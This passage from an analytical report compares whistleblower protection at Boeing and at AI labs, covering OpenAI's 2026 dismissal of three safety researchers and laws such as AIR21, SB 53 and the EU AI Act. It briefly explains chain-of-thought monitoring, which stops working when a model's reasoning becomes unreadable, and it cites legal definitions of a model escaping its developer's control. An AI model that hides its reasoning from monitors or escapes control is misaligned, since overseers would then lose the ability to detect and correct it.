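A resignation can also make later warnings less likely, especially if the most outspoken person leaves. Suppose one member of a team of five has a 60 percent chance of reporting a danger and each of the others has a 10 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 26 percent. That rises to 29 percent if a quiet member resigns, but to 66 percent if the outspoken one does. The public may gain one well-informed warning and lose several later ones, unless the resignation frightens managers into listening or encourages others to speak.

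Leaving is easier in AI than in aviation. Researchers can move to a competitor, as Leike and Ziegler did, or to a nonprofit or a startup. Boeing is the only US manufacturer of large airliners, so an engineer who wants to keep designing them has few comparable employers. Curtis Ewbank left in protest in 2015 and was back by 2018. John Barnett looked for transfers within Boeing, and Martin Bickeboeller stayed for decades while he complained. In Hirschman's terms, exit was difficult for them, which gave them more reason to use voice. Boeing's smaller number of famous resignations therefore doesn't show that its engineers were more content or that AI labs treat dissenters worse.

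Boeing's engineers also had a union, SPEEA. It could publicize the case of two engineers whom a manager had marked down, so neither had to go to the press. Boeing also has to bargain with SPEEA over working conditions. An open letter gives AI researchers some of the same protection, since a lab would find it hard to fire 330 people at once. But OpenAI has no duty to negotiate with the signers, and each of them still has to raise any further specific concern alone.

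## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The accusation concerned specific disclosures, not general warnings about AI. The researchers deny wrongdoing and say that talking to outside experts was part of their work. Neither side has published the records that would show who is right.

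### What the three did at OpenAI

Korbak and Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read this chain of thought for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. This monitoring stops working if a model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on the subject with researchers from several companies.

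Korbak had worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he studied why monitorability had dropped in the Astra models, and he was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni also worked on that investigation. He had been a founding member of Apollo Research, another evaluator, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI safety institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing", which the July open letter made popular. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among those who eventually signed that letter.

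Korbak's job required him to tell outsiders things that OpenAI kept from the public, and Balesni had to discuss how models work to negotiate with other companies. Wang's work, as the three describe it, depended less on contact with outsiders.

### The leak investigation

On September 1, *The Information* published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes later reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. That month, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

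That same month, OpenAI was promising outsiders more access. It had given METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which critics had called too short. On September 12, Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord at the end of the month, two days before the company fired the three researchers. The accord committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

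Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The *Journal* reported the dismissals the same day and said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organization. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three people, whom it did not name, and said they had gone "outside established company procedures." OpenAI added that its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust, and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*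 (Nolan, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers.

### The open letter and OpenAI's answer

On October 8 the three published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they were not the source for The Information and did not know who was. They also said they had no motive, because the article had undermined their effort to get companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. This is plausible, but someone who wanted to stop such a design might have thought publicity would help.

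They had also heard a rumor inside the company that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had been unable to respond. They urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

OpenAI replied on X the next morning that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the three had shared or with whom.

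NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

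### The Signal chats and the letter from Congress

Later in October, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The company had found Signal chats with Greenblatt in which someone had turned on disappearing messages. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

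The disappearing-message setting is weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want messages to disappear, but so would many people who worry about hackers, and other OpenAI employees probably use the setting too. Messages that have disappeared also can't prove a leak or clear the people accused of one. But if the chats concerned company business, OpenAI could reasonably object to employees letting them disappear while several authorities were looking into its security incidents.

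On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's current pause on its most capable models until independent oversight is in place.

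It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the deadline. It did answer an August letter about the security incidents from Casar and dozens of other members of Congress, but Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been open enough. The October letter also criticized OpenAI's August reply for leaving out the emails in which two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring.

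### The accounts side by side

In its public statements, OpenAI accuses the three researchers as a group. Most of what is known about the individual cases comes from the researchers' posts about what OpenAI told them when it fired them.

| Researcher | What OpenAI alleges | What the researcher says | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Repeated policy violations, and a suspected leak of model designs | OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | OpenAI did invite METR in, but Korbak says he got no reason in writing |
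| Balesni | The same | OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups; he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | Nothing he shared is public |
| Wang | The same | OpenAI told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's email; she did so by accident and reported it within minutes | Email logs and IT requests should exist, but none are public |

Korbak's account conflicts with what OpenAI has told the press. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. Korbak may have misunderstood or misreported the meeting, or the head of safety may have given him only part of the reason. OpenAI may also have changed its explanation after seeing how bad the first one looked. John Barnett also pointed to changing explanations in his case against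 Boeing, and they are equally ambiguous here. A dismissal letter giving a specific reason would have prevented the dispute.

Balesni's case is the most open to honest disagreement. Removing sensitive details from a document requires deciding which details are sensitive, and OpenAI may have judged this differently. He says he coordinated with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported his work. They could confirm this, but they may have supported the goal of the negotiation without approving each document he sent.

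Wang's account hardly involves outsiders. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she says, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't, and the executive's messages then appeared among her own. If that is the whole story, firing her was very harsh, and her case seems to have little to do with leaks of model designs. But OpenAI says that each of the three violated its policies more than once, so it may have had other reasons for firing her. The published summaries of the *Journal*'s report differ on whether all three had chatted with Greenblatt or only some.

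### What employees could tell an outside evaluator

OpenAI says its policies were clear. The three researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its internal rules "in real time." Both accounts may be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing model designs but no rule about what an invited investigator may learn.

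If METR had asked why OpenAI's monitoring missed part of the incident, a full answer might have included how the model represents its reasoning, which is part of its design. An employee assigned to answer METR's questions could have thought the answer was authorized, while a security officer who found the same sentence in a private chat could have thought it was a leak. Nobody has reported such an exchange, but the two sides could disagree in this way without either lying.

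Who received the information and through what channel therefore matters. Redwood took part in the official investigation, so some of its staff were supposed to see internal records, but that would not automatically authorize employees to discuss other projects with a Redwood researcher on Signal. OpenAI says the violations went beyond work with an evaluator, which suggests that it makes this distinction, but it has not said which messages it objects to.

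In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The contrast is striking but a little unfair, because a company can invite auditors in and still want to decide what they see. A bank, for example, gives an auditor its accounts but forbids tellers to email them to friends. The writers help AI whistleblowers speak out, and they oppose letting AI companies police themselves. Their stronger point is that self-policing lets a company share only what it wants to. An evaluator who depends entirely on official channels will not hear from an employee who thinks the company has left something out.

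### Three ways to read the dismissals

The three researchers believe that OpenAI retaliated against them. Balesni wrote that the stated reason was a pretext and that OpenAI fired them for putting safety first. Their campaign inside the company for models that people can monitor supports this reading, because OpenAI was then releasing a model that was harder to monitor. So do the reasons they say OpenAI gave them, which were vague and, in Korbak's case, inconsistent with the public ones.

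Many other OpenAI employees have criticized the pace of AI development under their own names and kept their jobs. Three days before the dismissals, OpenAI delayed a model because its researchers had raised safety concerns. These facts make it less likely that OpenAI fired people simply for having such views, though a company can tolerate most of its critics and still punish the few who cause it the most trouble.

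It is also possible that OpenAI was enforcing ordinary confidentiality rules. Someone had apparently given a reporter details of a model design, and the police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position has good reason to investigate leaks, and it may be reluctant to describe what it found because doing so could reveal the secret or give the former employees grounds to sue.

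Both readings can be partly true. A company may fire someone for a real violation that it would have ignored in a less troublesome employee. Suppose that 80 percent of the researchers who work closely with outsiders have broken some rule about information, which is possible if the rules are unclear. An investigator who examined three of them at random would find violations by all three about 51 percent of the time. If only 5 percent had broken a rule, the chance would be about one in 8,000. So outsiders can infer little about OpenAI's motive from a finding that all three broke a rule unless they also know how common such violations were and how OpenAI chose whom to examine.

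Whatever the motive, the dismissals could stop other employees from raising concerns. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why." The vagueness probably makes this worse. If the company objects to two of ten kinds of contact with evaluators but says only that somebody crossed a line, a cautious employee may give up all ten, whereas naming the two would let employees safely continue with the rest. OpenAI could avoid much of this by publishing a rule about such contact, which wouldn't require describing what anyone had done.

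The phone requests may also have discouraged other employees from speaking up. An employee who has written to a reporter or a regulator has reason to fear having their phone inspected, even if the company is looking for something else. The evidence that employees were actually discouraged is thin so far, since it comes mainly from three people with a grievance. OpenAI could check by comparing how many concerns its staff raised before and after October 1, and evaluators could say whether their contacts at the company have become more guarded.

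OpenAI probably had a real reason to investigate, but it has not shown that any of the three leaked a model design, and the researchers have not shown that they were dismissed for their views on safety. The claim that the dismissals made other employees less willing to speak is easier to believe, because it does not depend on which side is right.

### Earlier disputed dismissals at OpenAI and Google

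OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 was similar in several ways. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had also fired Pavel Izmailov, a reasoning researcher who had spent time on the safety team. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner says he removed the confidential parts of what he shared with outsiders. In a podcast interview that June, he said OpenAI staff often shared safety ideas with outsiders to get feedback.

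This precedent helps both sides. After 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers had reason to know that the company might fire someone over a document that person considered harmless, so the three could have asked for written permission. But if staff went on sharing such material for two more years without punishment, it was reasonable to think the company accepted it. Aschenbrenner also has a stronger claim of retaliation than the three, because he says OpenAI cited his memo to the board as a reason for firing him.

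Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances, but she did not name the others. In January 2026 the company fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reported that OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation Beiermeister called "absolutely false." As with resignations, the press covers only the disputed firings.

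Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

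Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru's team had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Her colleagues responded that Google often approved papers at similarly short notice. If they were right, lateness alone cannot explain what happened, though Google could still have had an honest objection to the paper's quality.

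Mitchell then used a program to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying that she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Her case shows how closely a violation can be tied to a complaint, because an employee who suspects mistreatment needs documents to prove it, and collecting them may break a security rule. An employer could then fire her for breaking the rule and also welcome the chance to remove someone who complained.

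Gebru and Google disagreed over whether employees could publish criticism of a technology the company was developing. Her paper came out in 2021, so anyone can read it and judge it. As far as is known, the three OpenAI researchers were not trying to publish anything, so nobody outside the company can read what they shared and decide whether it was dangerous.

### Evidence that would separate retaliation from discipline

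An employer accused of retaliation can nearly always point to some rule the employee broke. The useful evidence shows whether the employer would have fired someone who broke the same rule but had never raised a concern.

| Evidence | Retaliation is more likely if | Ordinary discipline is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the time | Written rules allowed the contact, or OpenAI wrote them afterward | A rule that predates the contact clearly forbade it |
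| Treatment of others | Colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs | OpenAI also fired people who had never raised concerns |
| Timing | The investigation began after a quarrel over safety | It began with the leak and covered everyone who had access |
| Who decided | The people the three had challenged made the decision | People with no stake in the safety disputes made it |
| Reasons given | They changed, or do not match the investigators' notes | The same specific reason appears in the file from the start |

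The best test is probably how OpenAI treated other employees. The three say that OpenAI fired them for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier, which would be easy to check against colleagues' messages. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. It would be at least as useful to know how many employees shared similar material with outsiders and were not fired. The material would have to be comparable, because discussing a published method with Greenblatt is different from describing an unreleased design.

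Timing is weak evidence here, as it was for Barnett, because safety researchers often raise concerns. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, days before The Information's article, so an investigation that began in September could have been a response to either. The document that opened the investigation would be better evidence, since it should include a date, a list of suspects and the reason for suspecting them.

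It is not publicly known who made the decision. Korbak says the head of safety gave him the news, but that person may only have been passing on a decision made by the security team or executives. Even a security team with no interest in the safety disputes could be unknowingly biased if a manager had told it which employees to look at first.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, doubted that the law protected disclosures to private safety organizations. Nolan quotes him as saying that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait to judge them until he knew what the three researchers had shared. Both sides have some reason to keep that private. OpenAI would have to describe information it considers secret, and the researchers might commit the violation they deny if they published the messages in full.

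Official investigators could read the messages without making them public. OpenAI could decline the House Democrats' request. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both concern AI incidents and risks, but investigators who ask for OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face case may also receive what Korbak wrote to METR.

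## What whistleblower law protects in aviation and in AI

Employees who lose their jobs after raising a safety concern can ask a government agency or a court to decide whether the concern was the reason. Whether they have a case depends on what they reported and to whom. A Boeing engineer can use a federal statute written for aviation, while an AI researcher in the US has to rely mainly on state law.

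### How AIR21 works

The main US law for aviation whistleblowers is AIR21, whose text appears in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. It bars companies from firing or otherwise penalizing employees for reporting safety violations. It applies to companies with an FAA certificate to build aircraft or run an airline, and to their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The older wording in govinfo's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2015) covered only airlines and their contractors, so a Boeing engineer then would have had to argue that Boeing was an airline's contractor.

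AIR21 protects an employee who gives the employer or the federal government information about an actual or alleged violation of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on aviation safety. It also covers employees who are about to report, if the employer knows this, and people who testify or help in a proceeding. Employees who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative lose this protection.

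A complaint goes through several steps:

1. The employee files it with the Department of Labor within 90 days of the retaliation. OSHA, which is part of the department, investigates.
2. The employee makes an initial case that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. Otherwise OSHA has to dismiss the complaint.
3. The employer can end the investigation by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have done the same if the employee had never made the report.
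4. If neither side's showing ends the case, OSHA decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe the employee. The statute allows 60 days for this. OSHA can order the employer to take the employee back, even while the employer contests the finding.
5. Either side has 30 days to ask for a hearing. The department then issues a final order, which the loser can challenge in a federal appeals court.

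An employee who wins gets the job back, with lost pay, compensation for other harm and legal costs.

The contributing factor test favors employees because the report needs to be only one reason for the punishment. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. FordHarrison's *U.S. Supreme Court Decision Could Make it Harder for Employers* (2024) notes that AIR21 uses the same framework. Boeing could therefore lose a case if a manager punished an engineer for being too argumentative and the arguments were safety reports, even if the manager's view was sincere.

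The employer must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, which is harder than showing that this was more likely than not. If a judge were 60 percent sure that Boeing would have fired an engineer anyway for breaking a rule, Boeing would meet the lower standard. Courts do not put a number on "clear and convincing," but 60 percent would fall short.

### How AIR21 complaints end

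Despite the favorable test, few employees win at the first stage. OSHA made 484 determinations on AIR21 complaints in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It upheld 13 complaints (2.7 percent) and dismissed 330 (68 percent). Another 81 (17 percent) ended in settlement, and employees withdrew the other 60.

Across all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, it upheld only about 1 percent of complaints in those years, but another 24 percent settled. AIR21 complainants won or settled less often than complainants in general, in 19 percent of cases compared with 25 percent. They had done better in fiscal 2016, when 36 of 118 AIR21 cases ended in a settlement or a finding for the employee, according to OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21*. In 2023, 11 of 66 did.

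These figures don't show how often aviation companies retaliate. Employers may settle the strongest cases before OSHA rules on them, some complaints are weak or late, and an employee who loses can still go to a hearing. John Barnett lost at OSHA, but his estate later settled with Boeing. The figures also combine airlines with manufacturers, so Boeing's record could be better or worse.

OSHA's capacity has shrunk too. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that OSHA's whistleblower program went from 145 full-time staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases rose slightly, so the caseload grew from about 22 to 29 new cases per employee. The Labor Department's 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of the 114 staff to a new civil rights office, which would take over AIR21 and the other statutes outside general workplace safety. It is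 unclear whether this would make investigations faster or slower.

### The 2020 ban on interference

AIR21 helps only after an employer has punished someone. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress also tried to prevent the pressure that comes before punishment. The Act's section *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (Justia, 2020) makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, even if the unit member has not reported anything or been penalized.

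FindLaw's text of the same section defines two kinds of interference. One is "blatant or egregious" behavior, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence a unit member improperly. The other is giving unit members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The second kind could cover some of the conflicts between roles that Boeing's representatives described in 2016.

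The first kind is narrow. Quietly lowering an engineer's rating does real harm but may not be blatant, which may be why Boeing could tell one of the two engineers in SPEEA's 2024 complaint that the case did not meet the legal definition of interference. The penalty is also small. Under the general schedule in CustomsMobile's *Civil penalties*, an individual pays at most $1,100 per violation before adjustment for inflation. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the delivery schedule may gain more than that by breaking the rule, although a formal finding could also damage their career.

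### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the section protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law and who tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover independent contractors, whom AI labs often hire to test models. It also does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law, and this gap was one of the main complaints in the 2024 "right to warn" letter.

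California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved in September 2025, partly closed the second gap. SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it has extra rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as above the computing threshold, but newer models have probably put other labs above it since.

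Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself. The act makes some of a lab's promises enforceable, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. They are also barred from making misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An employee who sees a lab skip a test it promised in its framework can therefore report a breach of the law without proving that the model is dangerous.

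Only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. They are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the phrase could include either most staff whose work relates to safety or only a small part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide which. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

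The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack that a person carries out with a model's help does not count, however much damage it does. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a significant danger to one person.

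It is uncertain whether the law would protect the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring. The law covers reports to executives, but the employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the monitoring created a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in that followed did far less than $1 billion of damage, as far as is known. The employees would have had a simpler case if OpenAI had broken a promise in its published framework.

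A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and quarterly summaries of reports and responses to officers and directors (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). This makes it harder for a manager to withhold a warning, as happened with several warnings at Boeing.

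LawAI points out that SB 53 does not forbid a company from finding out who filed an anonymous report, and that this would be easier if only a few people can use the reporting channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case, so someone who sincerely reports a hunch could be identified and have no protection against retaliation.

An employee who sues can seek damages and a court order stopping the retaliation, and the employer bears the heavier burden of proof, much as under AIR21. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) nevertheless describes the act as a step forward, partly because the law protects internal reports and requires companies to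 post employees' rights.

### The European rules

Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the protections of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the act, with a planned start date of August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office has a dedicated reporting channel, which Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call the first in the world to specialize in AI.

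The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. Unlike AIR21 and SB 53, it can also protect people who go to the press if an official report got no proper response or if the public is in imminent danger.

Like section 1102.5, the directive mainly protects reports that someone broke the law. This limit matters less in the EU, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that ignores a serious danger may be violating the Act. But each member state implements the directive through its own law, and it is doubtful that any of these laws would much help a researcher who loses a job in San Francisco.

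### The proposals in Congress

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report problems to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. They could report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

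The bill takes its procedure and burdens of proof from AIR21. It adds double back pay and lets employees take their case to a jury if the Department of Labor has not decided it within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force employees into arbitration.

Read literally, the bill also adopts AIR21's 90-day deadline for the first complaint. Gitau and colleagues instead give the limit as six years, which is the bill's deadline for lawsuits. But an employee can sue only after filing a complaint with the department, so Congress should state the first deadline explicitly.

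Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and claim the employee was not protected. The wording could also fail to cover the earliest warnings. When an engineer tells a manager about a danger nobody has noticed, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so the engineer is not reporting a failure to respond.

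They also want the bill to mention equity. Median pay for an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44 to 57 percent of that is equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for a year would be about $480,000 to $624,000, roughly the engineer's total pay for that year. Unlike SEC Rule 21F-17, the bill does not prohibit contracts that discourage people from reporting. It also does not protect foreign employees who would lose their visas along with their jobs.

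The bill has support from whistleblower groups and LawAI, but it has moved slowly. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no action between the bill's referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 and June 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discussed an attempt that June to add nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

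Whistleblowers are not prominent in the newer federal proposals. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, included whistleblower protections and a three-year limit on state regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but not whistleblowers. The comparison of the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts by Hashim and colleagues doesn't mention them either. The bills may still protect whistleblowers, since short summaries leave a lot out.

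Even groups that want strict regulation have put other measures ahead of whistleblower protections. In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations said these protections deserved attention but did not include them in their minimum demands.

### Who can hear a warning

The table shows whether whistleblower law would protect an aircraft engineer or an AI researcher in California who reported a serious danger that is not clearly illegal.

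| Who hears the report | Aircraft engineer under AIR21 | AI researcher under California law | AI researcher under the proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Probably, if the engineer can tie the danger to an FAA standard | Only a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk | Probably, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| A regulator | The same, for the FAA | The same, for the attorney general or a federal authority | The same |
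| An outside evaluator | No | No | No |
| A newspaper | No | No | No |

Aviation engineers have an advantage over AI researchers because aviation has more standards they can cite. The engineer who asked in 2015 whether MCAS depended on one sensor could have pointed to federal guidance on single failures. Curtis Ewbank would have had a harder time making a case for synthetic airspeed, because no rule seems to have required it on the MAX. AI researchers are more often in Ewbank's position, without a rule to point to.

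Where the table has a "no," another law might still help the person, and the employer may still lack a good reason to fire them. AIR21 also covers an employee who "caused" information to reach the government, so an engineer who asked an outside expert to pass a warning to the FAA might have a case.

### Disclosures to private evaluators

Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubted that the law protected disclosures like those OpenAI alleged, and Nolan quotes him as saying that it probably should not. There are good reasons for this view. A private group cannot order a lab to fix anything and may have no legal duty to keep the lab's secrets. Anyone can start a safety organization, including a competitor or a foreign government that wants a model's design. An employee who can go to the attorney general has a lawful alternative, and labs might tell their safety staff less if any of them could share what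 they learned with a group of their choice.

But the lawful alternative may not work. LawAI's own analysis found that California's agencies need access to more AI expertise, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. METR's staff would probably understand a subtle flaw in a monitoring system much faster than state officials would. Companies also don't always volunteer this information. Koch and his co-writers point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it.

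A narrower rule could meet most of the objections. It would protect employees who talk to an evaluator that the lab has hired or the government has approved, provided that the employees share only what they need to explain the danger and the evaluator must keep it confidential. Labs would then know in advance who might receive their information. The rule would probably not cover a private chat with a researcher outside the lab. It could first apply to the outside auditors that developers are now supposed to hire.

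Until then, employees have a more limited option in Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets them anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help someone unsure whether a problem is serious, but it would help less if the answer depends on the confidential details.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect evaluators' own staff from retaliation by a lab, because the lab is not their employer. If METR's researchers told a regulator that a lab had misrepresented their results, the lab could respond by ending METR's access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a lab has given access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement. This should be less controversial than Bullock's case, because the information would still go to the government.

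### What Boeing shows about these laws

AIR21, a federal statute, covered Barnett, and he still alleged years of retaliation. His case doesn't prove that the law fails to deter employers. If it stopped nine out of ten managers from punishing an engineer, the tenth would still be sued, and nobody would hear about the other nine. Boeing's surveys can't show whether the law deters retaliation either, because the company changed much else after the crashes.

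Boeing's experience is better evidence of how slow the process can be. AIR21 gives OSHA 60 days to investigate and calls for prompt hearings, but Barnett filed in January 2017 and his hearing was not due until June 2024. An employee with a mortgage may have to settle or give up long before then. AIR21 doesn't let employees take a delayed case to a jury, but Sarbanes-Oxley does, and according to OSHA, employees took 89 cases to court that way between 2018 and 2023. Under the 180-day rule in the AI bill, Barnett could have asked for a jury in the summer of 2017.

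The 90-day deadline also suits dismissal better than the slower treatment that most of Boeing's complainants described. An employee who gets a poor rating may not want to file a legal complaint over it, and by the time several setbacks form a pattern, it may be too late to complain about the first. Barnett's 2014 review was more than two years old when he filed. California has partly eased the related problem of proving retaliation. Gitau and colleagues note that the state presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

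AIR21 would have done little for the warnings about MCAS. As far as is known, Boeing did not punish the engineers who asked about the sensor and repeated activation. Colleagues gave them wrong answers, and the questions went no further. An engineer who has accepted a wrong answer has no reason to file a complaint, even if the law would protect it.

The law was most useful when an engineer could go to a regulator, as Martin Bickeboeller did with his concerns about 787 suppliers. An AI researcher who reports a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general may have similar legal protection, but the attorney general, unlike an aviation regulator, cannot withhold a certificate the lab needs.
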